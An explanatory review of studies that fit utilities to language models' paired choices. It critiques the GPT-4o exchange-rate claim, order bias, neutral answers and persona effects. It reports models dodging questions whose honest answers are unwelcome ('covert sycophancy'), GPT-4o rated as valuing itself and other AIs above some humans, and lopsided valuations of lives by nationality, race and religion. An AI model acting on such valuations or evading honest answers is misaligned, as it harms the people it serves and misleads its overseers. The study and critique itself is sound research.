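*How AI Systems Think About Education*, published by Daniel Autenrieth in March 2026, applied the same kind of utility model to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Autenrieth first ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see the group's judgments in between. Ten experts drew up 48 principles for educational AI at a workshop. A panel of 23 then rated each one's importance from 1 to 9 and reached consensus on 29 of them. Autenrieth counted a principle as having consensus if at least 70% of its ratings were 8 or 9, with little spread. Seventeen of the panelists took part in a final round on disputed points.

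He wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 judged every pair of the resulting 144 scenarios five times in each order, so no sampling rule affected which pairs entered the data.

The answers were very consistent. Of 10,000 random sets of three scenarios, only 22 formed a cycle, which gives the reported transitivity of 99.78%. All ten answers agreed in 73.9% of pairs. The fitted utilities predicted the majority choice in 92.79% of pairs.

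That accuracy was measured on the pairs used in the fitting, so it isn't directly comparable with the 92.0% for GPT-4o. Using the same pairs probably raises it only slightly, because the fitted model has only 288 parameters for more than 10,000 pairs. Ties affect the accuracy more, because GPT-5.1 split its answers evenly on 1,018 pairs. The utilities missed only 742 pairs, so some ties must have been counted as correct predictions. If half were, accuracy on the remaining pairs is about 97.5%.

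The design of the scenarios makes high accuracy easier to reach. Two thirds of the pairs compare scenarios of different types, such as one that follows a principle and one that contradicts another principle. If GPT-5.1 always chose the more favourable type, a ranking with only three levels would predict about 84% of all pairs, assuming random guesses were right for half of the pairs within a level. The overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the utilities rank the 48 favourable scenarios among themselves, which is the more interesting question.

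GPT-5.1's highest fitted utility was +6.62, for automatically adapting material for people with visual impairments, and its lowest was −9.65, for presenting Western culture as superior. It also favoured letting learners discover patterns for themselves and rejected sorting learners by cultural background. On the principles where the experts agreed, its preferences mostly matched theirs.

Autenrieth's main claim is that GPT-5.1 also favours one side where experts disagree. The four principles about emotions and aesthetics divided the panel most. In the final round, 5.9% of the panel wanted an AI to provide emotional support directly, 47.1% wanted it to recognise stress and refer the learner to a person, and 47.1% thought the choice depended on context. Yet scenarios from this group won 60% of their comparisons, the highest rate of the eight groups.

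The 60% is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 prioritises emotional support. Each group contains favourable, neutral and unfavourable scenarios, so its average depends partly on how bad the unfavourable ones are. Ignoring a learner's mood is a milder fault than teaching cultural superiority, and a group with milder faults will win more often. Comparing direct support with referral to a person would address the experts' actual disagreement.

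The evidence on false balance is more direct. GPT-5.1's fitted utility was −6.28 for presenting false balance between views and +5.15 for separating facts from opinions. In the final round, 52.9% of experts thought both neutrality and actively conveying values were important, 29.4% preferred conveying values and 17.6% preferred neutrality. The study tested only GPT-5.1, with all scenarios in German, and Autenrieth notes that the model's preferences may not predict how it behaves in a long tutoring session.

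### Choices between tasks

Wang and colleagues' experiments come closer to measuring revealed preferences than those in *Utility Engineering*, because the model has to do what it chooses. To save money, they cut off the work tasks after 300 tokens (pieces of words) without warning the models. The experiments cost about $800 in total.

The question experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, nine of which contained real questions from Quora. The researchers fixed the pairs in advance. They numbered the questions in each category from 1 to 20 and compared only questions with the same number, which gave 900 pairs. The work-task experiment used the same design for 180 tasks from nine sectors of the economy, which gave 720 pairs. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for the tendency to favour one position.

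Each question appeared in only nine pairs, so its individual score is rough, but each category appeared in 180. The design is therefore sensible for comparing categories but poor for ranking individual questions, where active sampling helps more.

Nearly every model preferred the tenth category, "leisure" questions. The researchers let models write freely, then wrote questions to elicit similar texts. Many of the free texts were contemplative essays on subjects such as memory or attention. Product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked lowest. The the highest and lowest categories were typically more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 600 points, the higher category would be chosen about 97% of the time.

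The leisure result is confounded because a language model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the rest. Models also preferred well-written questions, so style may explain part of the gap. A fairer test would use leisure questions written by people, or all 200 questions rewritten by a model.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of individual features while holding others constant. Models avoided obscene questions (−463 points) and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome (−310), and preferred those that allowed a very helpful answer (+204). The researchers call avoiding unwelcome answers "covert sycophancy". The models themselves labelled the questions for these features and often disagreed, so the exact sizes of the effects are less reliable than their directions.

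A separate experiment offered each model a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Because the two versions differ only in length, the result is easier to interpret than a comparison of unrelated questions.

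### AI welfare and other later uses

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) extends the method to what its researchers call functional wellbeing, the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. Fortune (2026) reported that the study covered 56 models. The researchers showed models pairs of experiences, including conversations with distressed users, routine clerical work and attempts to bypass safety rules, and fitted utilities to the models' choices. Creative work and kindness scored high, and abuse from users scored low.

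The zero point of a fitted utility is a convention, so an experience can rank last on a list and still be good for the model. The study therefore needs other evidence for the zero point it claims to find. It reports that models use a stop button more when experiences fall below that point.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) also compared the fitted utilities with models' reports about themselves. The correlation between the two averaged 0.47 across 42 models, a modest relationship equivalent to about 22% shared variance. Agreement was higher in more capable models, with the same two possible explanations as the trend in coherence.

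*Do bots feel bad?* also notes that the researchers sometimes describe their measures as tracking "valenced experiences" or a "felt state", and sometimes as tracking functional correlates of wellbeing. The comparisons support only a functional description, because a model could rank experiences consistently without feeling anything.

Several of these later studies did not use active sampling, even though they borrowed other parts of the method.

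| Study | Items | Pairs compared | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Systems Think About Education* | 144 | 10,296 | Every pair |
| *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* | Any number | All | Every pair, in both orders and several wordings |
| Wang and colleagues, questions | 200 | 900 | Fixed in advance, across categories |
| Wang and colleagues, work tasks | 180 | 720 | Fixed in advance, across sectors |

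*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of transferring beliefs between saved versions of a model, chooses pairs adaptively. Its program compares each of 500 items with five partners in each of five rounds, or 12,500 comparisons in total. If each comparison is a single prompt, that is about a fourteenth of the calls *Utility Engineering* made for each model.

The researchers also fix every item's standard deviation at 1, which halves the number of parameters. The fitted model then can't give the car a wide spread and the sums of money narrow ones, but utility gaps are easier to compare between language models, because a more decisive language model now has larger gaps instead of smaller variances. They measure decisiveness as the average distance of the predicted choice probabilities from 0.5 over all 124,750 pairs, so the result doesn't depend directly on which pairs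 the sampler picked.

The cycle measure uses sets of three items that are adjacent in the fitted ranking. These comparisons are the hardest to keep consistent, so the percentage of cycles should be higher than for random sets of three. A model could therefore look less coherent by this measure than GPT-4o did in 2025 and still be more coherent.

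## Where does the claim that GPT-4o trades ten American lives for one Japanese life come from?

The claim comes from a chart caption in the February 2025 version of a paper by Mazeika and colleagues, which described GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The conference version repeats the sentence. The researchers calculated this figure from utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers; GPT-4o never gave it as an answer. The figure is an exchange rate, the number of units of one good whose fitted utility equals that of a given number of units of another. Calculating it requires the distances between utilities, which the answers determine much less firmly than the order of the utilities.

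### From utilities to a ratio

Each outcome in the experiment names a good and an amount, such as ten people from the United States being saved from a terminal illness. The researchers fit a utility to every such outcome, as in the main experiments. At this stage nothing forces the utility of saving 20 people to be higher than that of saving ten. They then summarise each good's utilities with a curve:

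$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here N is the amount and ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 1 is zero, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a measures how quickly utility rises with the amount. Every doubling adds the same utility, so going from one life to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

To find how many units of good i are worth N units of good j, the researchers set the two curves equal and solve for the unknown amount:

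$$a_i \ln N_i + b_i = a_j \ln N_j + b_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad N_i = \exp\left(\frac{a_j \ln N_j + b_j - b_i}{a_i}\right)$$

If both goods have the same slope a, this simplifies to

$$\frac{N_i}{N_j} = e^{(b_j - b_i)/a}$$

If the slope is 0.5 for both countries, and saving one Japanese person has a utility 1.15 higher than saving one American, the ratio is e raised to the power 1.15/0.5 = 2.3, or about 10 American lives per Japanese life.

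If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives. If the Japanese slope were 0.6 and the American one stayed at 0.5, one Japanese life would still equal ten American lives, but 100 Japanese lives would equal about 2,500 American ones, a ratio of 25. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions so that the rates are reciprocal, but they don't state in their description which amounts they use. When they average rates across models or goods, they take the geometric mean, so rates of 10 and 1/10 average to 1.

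### How errors and flat curves affect the ratio

Because the formula is exponential, small errors in utility become large errors in the ratio. In the example, an error of 0.2 in the gap multiplies or divides the ratio by about 1.5, so the true value could be anywhere from 6.7 to 15. An error in the slope also changes the ratio, which is 18 at a slope of 0.4 and 6.8 at a slope of 0.6 if the gap stays at 1.15.

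Errors of this size are plausible. One of the paper's researchers recalled in an online discussion that utilities estimated from actively sampled pairs correlated at between 0.90 and 0.97 with utilities estimated from every pair. Suppose the correlation is 0.95, the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each country appears with seven amounts. If the errors are independent, the gap between two curves with known slopes has a standard error of about 0.17. An error of that size changes the ratio by a factor of 1.4, so a ratio of 10 would be hard to distinguish from 7 or 14, but easy to distinguish from 1.

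A bigger problem is that the same ratio can describe very different behaviour. Because the ratio is calculated by dividing by the slope, a slight preference between countries produces a large ratio if the number of people has little effect on the language model's answers. The table gives the predicted share of answers that favour saving one Japanese person over various numbers of Americans, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each outcome. The exchange rate is ten to one in both columns.

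| Americans saved in the other option | Slope 0.5, gap 1.15 | Slope 0.1, gap 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 63% |
| 5 | 69% | 54% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 31% | 46% |
| 100 | 5% | 37% |

The first column describes a strong preference by nationality in a model whose choices also depend on the number of people. The second describes a mild preference in a model whose choices barely depend on that number, so it chooses one Japanese person over 100 Americans more than a third of the time. That would be a serious fault, but mostly a failure to account for how many people are involved. Publishing the slopes next to the exchange rates would let readers tell the two cases apart.

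A ratio of ten also doesn't mean that one additional Japanese life is worth ten additional American lives. Suppose a model's utility for saving people from both countries is the sum of the two curves, each with a slope of 0.5. If 1,000 people from each country are already safe, saving one more person from either country adds about 0.0005. The countries differ only in b, which stays the same however many people are saved, so the rate for additional lives would be one to one. The experiment didn't compare combinations of outcomes, so we can't tell from it whether the utilities add up this way. But "trade off" usually suggests giving up some of one thing for more of another, and the curves alone don't show how GPT-4o would do that.

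### Direct choices and dropped goods

Most exchange rates don't correspond to any question the researchers asked. The amounts come from a fixed list, and the point where two curves are equal usually falls between two listed amounts. The sampler also skips most pairs when the list of outcomes is long. For example, 11 countries with seven amounts each would give 77 outcomes and 2,926 pairs, and the default budget covers about a third of those pairs. The sampler favours near-ties, so some questions would probably be close to the calculated ratio. But the ratio depends on every answer that helped to place either curve, including answers about other countries.

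Checking this directly would take only 100 prompts, 20 for each of the five comparisons in the table. The results would show where GPT-4o's answers split evenly and how quickly they change on either side of that point. The researchers' account of the exchange rates includes no such check.

Some exchange rates for named individuals may lie far outside the range of the questions. The researchers measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years (one unit is a year of life in full health), and their plot of GPT-4o's utilities covers amounts from about 0.1 to 10 years. The most lopsided comparison within that range is 100 to one, but the exchange-rate chart's axis runs from 0.00001 to 1,000. Any rate beyond 100 to one depends on the logarithmic curve holding for amounts that GPT-4o never compared.

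Mazeika and colleagues drop a good from the charts when the mean squared error of its fitted curve is above 0.05. At that limit, a typical utility is about 0.22 away from the curve. The rule is sensible, because an exchange rate means little if the curve behind it doesn't describe the utilities. However, because the charts include only goods that follow the assumed curve, they can't show how often the assumption fails. The rule made no difference for the named individuals, since all 13 people and AIs in the plot of curves also appear in the chart.

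The rule doesn't exclude countries with flat curves. If GPT-4o gave nearly the same utility to saving one person and saving 1,000, an almost horizontal line would fit very well and the country would stay in the chart. But the ratio is least reliable when the slope is close to zero, because calculating it involves dividing by the slope. A researcher could exclude these countries by also requiring the slope to be large compared with its standard error.

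### Countries, religions and individuals

The chart of countries sets the value of a Japanese life at 1. From highest to lowest, the order is Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The five countries above Japan are poorer than the five below it. This might reflect a view that people in poorer countries need help more, or an assumption that Americans with a terminal illness would get treatment anyway. It could also reflect how people write about these countries in the training data.

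Pirate Wires, an online publication, reported from the same chart that GPT-4o values Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. This is compatible with the figure of ten American lives for one Japanese life. A reader who reran the released code with the original question found a rate of 1.87 for Nigeria relative to Japan, and 1.87 times ten is close to 20.

Accounts differ, though, on which question produced the figure. Pirate Wires attributes it to a measure called "deaths", whereas the researchers said online that the question was about saving people from terminal illness. The researchers' account is more likely, because the reader who reran the code got almost the same chart from the terminal-illness question. The wording matters because a higher utility would normally mean that the model values a country's people more if the question is about saving them, but less if it is about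 their deaths.

A diagram elsewhere in the paper gives "1 U.S. Life = 5 Norway Lives" as an example of an undesirable exchange rate. That rate would put American lives above Norwegian ones, but the chart puts American lives below those from all four European countries it includes. Norway isn't in the chart, so the diagram is probably just an illustration.

For religions, the order from highest to lowest value is Muslim, atheist, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and Christian, with roughly ten Christian lives valued the same as one atheist life. The conference version also mentions exchange rates that favour AIs over animals.

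Among individuals, GPT-4o's utility is highest for the wellbeing of Malala Yousafzai, followed by that of GPT-4o itself and then "a middle-class American". Bernie Sanders, Beyoncé, Oprah Winfrey, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Joe Biden and Paris Hilton come next. Another AI agent ranks below them but above Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is "selfish" and values other AIs above certain humans.

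The evidence that GPT-4o is selfish depends on the word "you". The chart labels the entry "GPT-4o (self-valuation)", but the plot of the underlying utilities labels it "You". Language models learn from text in which "you" nearly always means a person, so GPT-4o may answer as if the question were addressed to one. A small re-run with GPT-4o mini supports this explanation. Life years had a much higher utility when they went to "you" than when the text added that "you" were an AI assistant, and a lower utility still when they went to an AI assistant in the third person. It is also unclear what a year of full health would mean for a program.

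A low exchange rate doesn't establish the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that AIs are "anti-aligned with specific individuals". Someone can rank last even if every extra healthy year for them raises the model's utility. To show anti-alignment, the researchers would need to find that the model's utility falls as the person gains healthy years.

### Whether GPT-4o would act on the ratio

Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's population over another's if asked outright. They treat the denial as superficial and the exchange rates as its underlying values, which are "only evident through large-scale utility analysis".

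Both the forced choices and the denial are answers to questions, and the denial is closer to what a person who asks GPT-4o about the value of lives would see. Developers train models to reject such rankings, so a denial is weak evidence that no preference exists. A forced choice is also weak evidence that a preference does exist, because the model can't reject the comparison. Tests that add a neutral answer address this limitation directly. The disagreement shows that GPT-4o's answers depend on the format, but not which format reveals what the model would do.

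Soon after the paper appeared, critics raised the related objection that the exchange-rate experiment did not test GPT-4o's advice or actions. The researchers collected one-letter answers about which state of the world GPT-4o preferred, then fitted two sets of curves to them. But someone who reads that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life will probably take it as a prediction about advice or action. They might expect GPT-4o to recommend sacrificing Americans when advising on a military conflict, to count a Japanese life ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or to tolerate more fatal accidents among American workers if it ran a company. Researchers could test each prediction by simulating the situation and changing only the nationalities.

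One of the paper's researchers replied that preferences about hypothetical situations are still worth studying. If a person says they hate people from some country, most of us would worry even without evidence that they would hurt anyone. He also pointed out that the logarithmic curves fit very well, so the second step loses little information.

The first reply is a good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't support the caption's wording. Someone who says they hate a group has volunteered an attitude, whereas GPT-4o had to pick one of two options, and the researchers themselves say it may reject the ranking when asked about it directly. The second reply addresses only whether the curves summarise the utilities accurately. The critics doubted that the model's conduct can be inferred from those utilities, and a perfect fit wouldn't remove that doubt. A more accurate caption would give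 the ratio as a summary of GPT-4o's answers to one type of question. Finding out whether outcomes like these motivate a model to do any work would need different experiments.

### Results for newer models

In late 2025 an independent analyst applied a similar method to newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. The published results mostly concern race, sex, religion and immigration status, so they don't directly test the ratio between American and Japanese lives. But they show whether large differences between groups were unique to GPT-4o.

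Most of the models' utilities differed widely between racial groups, but the pattern varied. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's utilities, a white person's life was worth one eighth of a black person's and one eighteenth of a South Asian person's. GPT-5's utilities were almost equal for every group except white people, whose lives were worth about one twentieth as much as the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 resembled GPT-5. Grok 4 Fast's utilities were close to equal across race and sex. The analyst suspected that its developer, xAI, had aimed for this, but had no direct evidence.

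Preferences by sex were smaller and more consistent in direction. The models generally preferred saving women to saving men. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man's life at about two thirds of a woman's, and GPT-5 Mini valued it at less than a quarter.

The religious ranking partly held in other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 both ranked Jewish and Muslim lives near the top and Buddhist and Christian lives near the bottom, much as GPT-4o had. But DeepSeek's utilities for atheists were low, unlike GPT-4o's, which were high.

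Models even differed in whether they valued immigrants or native-born Americans more. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants more than 40 times as much as native-born Americans, while DeepSeek V3.1 valued native-born Americans 4.3 times as much as skilled immigrants. This is evidence against the idea that all capable models share one scale of human worth, although models can agree on most items in a varied list and still disagree about particular groups.

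The most extreme figure was Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio of about 7,000 to one between undocumented immigrants and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents. With a slope of 0.5, a ratio that large implies a utility gap of 4.4, which is most of the range from −3 to 3 that Mazeika and colleagues found for their main list. With a slope of 0.1, it implies a gap of only 0.9. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show how strongly the model favoured one group over the other when the numbers were equal.

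In the same online discussion, one of the paper's researchers reported that exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering. He compared the utilities measured without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgments. If the result holds up, the published ratios mainly describe how models answer without reasoning. They still matter for applications that use a model that way, but they would be a poor guide to a system that reasons before making a decision about people's lives.

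In Claude Haiku 4.5's results for immigrants, "undocumented immigrants" ranked first and "illegal aliens" ranked second from last. The two terms refer to largely the same people, so no consistent valuation of their lives could produce both rankings. The model was probably responding in part to the tone of the words, or to the political views of people who use them, and the same could be true of its answers about any other group.

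## How much do the utilities depend on how the question is put?

A language model's choice between two outcomes can depend on which one comes first, even if their wording stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask about each pair in both orders and pool the answers, a method called order averaging. They also changed the language, punctuation and phrasing of the question, and the utilities stayed much the same. Other researchers have since changed the task itself, for example by allowing a neutral answer or by making the choice part of writing a news article, and this made more difference.

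### "A" in both orders

When neither outcome in a pair won 70% of the answers, each model tended to favour the same letter regardless of which outcome it labelled. GPT-4o often answered "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". This was less common in larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as a way of expressing indifference. A model that has no preference but must answer "A" or "B" could settle on one letter as a placeholder. In their example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, even after they swapped the options. It stopped doing so when they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000. They also found that, across a wide range of models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out pairs much better with order averaging than without it. They call this "strong evidence" that order effects signal neutrality.

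The same behaviour could come from a position bias that outweighs a weak preference. Suppose the log-odds of answering "A" are the model's preference for the outcome listed there plus a constant bias b towards the letter. If d is the preference for a kayak over a parrot, also in log-odds, the pooled choice probability is

$$\bar{P} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(d + b) + \sigma(d - b)\right]$$

where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model. With a preference of 1 and no bias, the model chooses the kayak 73% of the time. With a bias of 4, it chooses the kayak 99.3% of the time when the kayak comes first and 4.7% of the time when it comes second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference.

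| Preference (log-odds) | No bias | Bias of 2 | Bias of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Order averaging never reverses a preference in this model, but it makes every preference look weaker and shrinks the weakest by the largest factor. With a bias of 4, a utility model that ignores the bias would estimate the preference of 1 as 0.08 and the preference of 5 as 1.86, so the second would look 23 times as strong as the first instead of five times. This distortion affects exchange rates much more than rankings.

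The evidence from Mazeika and colleagues fits both explanations. A biased model would also choose by the amount of money once the sum was high or low enough for its preference to exceed the bias, so GPT-4o's true point of indifference could be 2,000 or 6,000 dollars as easily as 3,000. The better fit doesn't distinguish the explanations either. If a model answers "A" because of a bias, asking in only one order records a preference unrelated to the outcomes, and pooling both orders removes that error whatever caused it. Licht and colleagues average over both orders when they ask models which of two political advertisements is more negative. They call the problem positional bias, and indifference between prizes can't explain it in that task.

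The two explanations predict different patterns of answers. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and 3,000 dollars, it should answer "A" equally often in both orders. If it slightly prefers the car, it should answer "A" a little more often when the car is option A, for example 99.3% of the time rather than 95.3%. Ten answers per order are far too few to detect that difference. The probabilities the model assigns to the two letters would show it directly, if the developer makes them available.

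### Adding a term for position

Active sampling often runs into this problem because it picks pairs of outcomes with similar utilities, where a bias most easily outweighs the preference. A pair that would split 60–40 without any bias splits 50.7–49.3 with a bias of 4. The sampler then uses its questions on pairs whose answers give almost no information about which outcome the model prefers.

A strong bias even removes the usual advantage of near-ties. If the bias is 4 and the outcomes are exactly tied, the model answers "A" 98% of the time in both orders, so each answer gives little information about the gap. If the model instead prefers one outcome by 4, its answers give about seven times as much information, because the bias and the preference cancel in one of the two orders and the model chooses each outcome half the time in that order. GPT-4o's high average confidence suggests that most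 of its pairs don't have this problem, but weaker models are less decisive and more prone to order effects.

A researcher can correct for a constant bias by including it in the utility model. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, do this in a study of hospital planning. One of their models is a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term:

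$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma(s_x - s_y + \gamma z)$$

Here z is 1 when x comes first and −1 when it comes second, and γ is the strength of the position effect. In the kayak example, fitting this model to enough answers would give a γ of 4 and a utility gap of 1. Wang and colleagues used a similar term in their study of choices between tasks. For 500 outcomes, γ would add one parameter to the 1,000 that *Utility Engineering* already fits.

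The bias term can't recover information missing from the answers. With ten answers in each order, a model with a preference of 1 and a bias of 4 has a 58% chance of answering "A" all 20 times. Such a pair shows only that the bias is probably larger than the preference. With an open-source model, a researcher can avoid this by reading the letter probabilities and averaging the log-odds across the two orders, rather than the probabilities. The log-odds of choosing the kayak are 5 in one order and −3 in the other, which average to the true preference of 1.

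Boresta and colleagues also show how much of a model's behaviour can be explained by the position of the options. They asked two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, to choose between ways of running an emergency department. Each option gave an average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The prompts cast the models as a patient, a physician or an operations manager. The researchers fitted their choice models to 24 pairs and tested them on 31 others, in both orders.

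For the 9B model, a formula that used both the waiting times and the opening hours predicted between 85.5% and 90.3% of the held-out choices, depending on the role. A formula that used only the order of the options had the same accuracy, because both formulas predicted "Option 1" every time. For the 27B model, waiting times and opening hours clearly improved the predictions for the patient and the operations manager, but not for the physician. The model still chose the first option in 69% to 82% of its held-out answers.

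Models picked the same option in both orders for between 19% and 61% of pairs. If position had no effect, this share would average at least 50%, even for a model that answered at random. It was below 50% in five of the six combinations of model and role.

The most useful evidence about indifference comes from five extra pairs in which one option had both shorter waits and fewer opening hours to staff. The 9B model chose the worse option in six of 30 answers, and all six times the better option was listed second. Indifference is a poor explanation for this, since the model had no apparent reason to be indifferent. The 27B model always chose the better option, so its order effects appeared only where there was a real trade-off, as the indifference explanation predicts. The bias explanation also predicts this if the better options were good enough to outweigh the bias. These were compressed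 versions of fairly small models, so the result doesn't settle what GPT-4o was doing.

Boresta and colleagues warn that preferences may still depend on order after the position term is removed. The correction assumes the same bias for every pair. If a model chooses "A" by default only when it is indifferent, the bias disappears for strong preferences, so a constant term describes it badly. Researchers could compare both versions on held-out pairs, which would also test the two explanations against each other.

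### Changes that preserve the task

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the prompt alter the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They made five kinds of change:

- They translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They rephrased the question, for example as "Which of these choices would you select?"
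- They replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2".
- They put the question after a long software task, in which the model first received code and wrote a correction for it.

They fitted the utilities again for each version and calculated the correlations between the mean utilities. They report high correlations throughout. Their baseline was random utilities, which should have a correlation of about zero with anything. That baseline is easy to exceed, and the correlation between two runs of the same prompt would have been a more useful comparison.

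High correlations rule out some explanations. A program that always picks the alphabetically first outcome would produce an unrelated ranking after the outcomes were translated into Korean. Stable utilities across languages therefore show that the answers depend on something in the meaning of the outcomes, though this could be as simple as how pleasant an event seems.

Two highly correlated sets of utilities can also rank many pairs of outcomes differently. If the two sets follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.95, they rank about 10% of pairs differently, which is about 12,600 pairs for 500 outcomes. At a correlation of 0.99, they still rank 4.5% of pairs differently.

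Utilities can change considerably within categories even when the overall correlation stays high. Suppose that differences between categories, such as gifts, disasters and political events, account for 90% of the variation in utilities. If a new prompt leaves the category averages unchanged but reduces the correlation within categories to 0.5, the overall correlation is still 0.95. The model would still prefer kayaks to asteroid impacts, but its preferences between similar policies would change considerably. Reporting the correlation within each category would show these changes.

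The software test has a similar limitation. Mazeika and colleagues followed seven randomly chosen outcomes over ten points in a software log and describe the drift as minimal. GPT-4o mini's utilities had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If these are changes per point, the largest would add up to about 0.6 over the log, a tenth of the range from −3 to 3. A shift of that size would rarely change the order of outcomes with very different utilities, such as a kayak and an asteroid, but it could reorder many outcomes with similar utilities.

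Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found individual survey answers much less stable. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between people of different countries.

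The two findings are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues pool both orders and combine thousands of answers before calculating a correlation, so many distortions cancel. The survey experiment measured those distortions directly. A user who asks a model one question gets one answer, with the options in one order, so the stability of the fitted utilities is weak evidence that this answer is stable.

### A neutral answer

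All five checks required the model to choose one of the two outcomes. Khan and colleagues tested this requirement on the 11 countries in the chart of exchange rates. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from every pair of countries, in both directions and three times each. One version used a four-point scale, on which every answer favoured one of the countries, and the other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

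On a four-point scale, GPT-4o's average ratings put some countries above others, as in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so every country had the same score. Khan and colleagues did not calculate exchange rates, so their four-point result reproduces the unequal ranking but not the size of the differences.

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's answers are largely "constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms" and not signs of stable internal preferences. The experiment shows clearly that GPT-4o doesn't rank lives when it can give a neutral answer. It doesn't show that GPT-4o values all lives equally, although the caption to their chart describes the result that way. An indifferent model should have no consistent favourites on the four-point scale once the researchers average over both directions, but GPT-4o did. Training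 to reject comparisons between nationalities could explain why GPT-4o chose the neutral answer so often, and a weak association with certain countries could explain the ranking that appears when that answer is unavailable.

A follow-up could vary the numbers of people to test whether a model that answers "No preference" values lives equally or is refusing to compare them. A model that values lives equally should prefer saving ten Americans to saving one Japanese person, even if "No preference" is available, so a model that still chooses "No preference" is refusing to compare.

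Models also differ in how often they give neutral answers, and these differences look like response habits. In the experiments by Mahajan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 usually still chose a side when they could reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Versions of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral replies in nearly all the written dilemmas, and Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time. It seems unlikely that the Mistral models were indifferent in almost every dilemma while the Llama models had firm views. A neutral option provides information that a forced choice hides, but it also introduces its own biases.

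*Utility Engineering* could have used both formats, first asking the model whether it has a preference and then asking it to choose anyway. It could then have reported each outcome's utility alongside its share of neutral answers. That share would probably be low for kayaks and coffee mugs. For lives in different countries, readers would probably see a high share and know that the ranking depends on a forced choice.

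### Reasoning before answering

The standard prompt allows only a single-letter answer, so the model can't write out any reasoning first. Khan and colleagues measured the effect of allowing reasoning in a simulated hiring task. They had GPT-4o rewrite real cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Models then rated which cover letter they preferred, either directly or after giving their reasons.

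Reasoning had a statistically significant effect on three of the six dimensions. The effect size, measured as a weighted difference between average ratings, was 0.77 for long-term versus short-term orientation and 0.49 for indulgence versus restraint. It was only 0.02 for attitudes to hierarchy. Switching from rating two letters jointly to rating them separately had an effect of at most 0.17.

These ratings concern job applicants, not states of the world, so the numbers don't carry over to the utilities. Reasoning may also have legitimately changed the task by drawing attention to what an employer needs. But the result shows that a quick answer can differ substantially from a considered one. One of the *Utility Engineering* researchers reported that exchange rates similarly moved closer to 1 when models reasoned.

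*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a design that could measure this for the original question, which is about two "observations about the state of the world". It gives that question to models with their reasoning mode on or off. The prompt asks for only "A" or "B" when reasoning is off, and when it is on, invites the model to take its time and give a final answer at the end. Because the two conditions differ in both reasoning mode and instructions, a third condition that changed only one of them would help identify the cause of any difference.

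It is unclear whether answers given with or without written reasoning deserve more weight. Reasoning may correct a careless association or lead the model to the answer that sounds most acceptable.

### Personas and deployment contexts

Telling a model to play a character, as in the experiment with simulated politicians, changes its utilities far more than translating the question does. This doesn't contradict the robustness checks, because the model was following an instruction to answer as someone else and need not have adopted that character's values. But it limits what the default utilities can predict, since companies often give a model a role before customers use it.

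Less dramatic roles can also matter. In the hiring task, Khan and colleagues cast the models as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role had a significant effect on three of the six cultural dimensions, although the researchers had expected all three roles to agree about a letter's quality. That expectation is debatable, since an applicant and a manager might reasonably look for different things. The effect of role was less clear in the hospital study. The 27B model's estimated weight on waiting times was 0.75 when it answered as a patient, 0.72 as a physician and 0.64 as an operations manager, and the margins of error overlapped.

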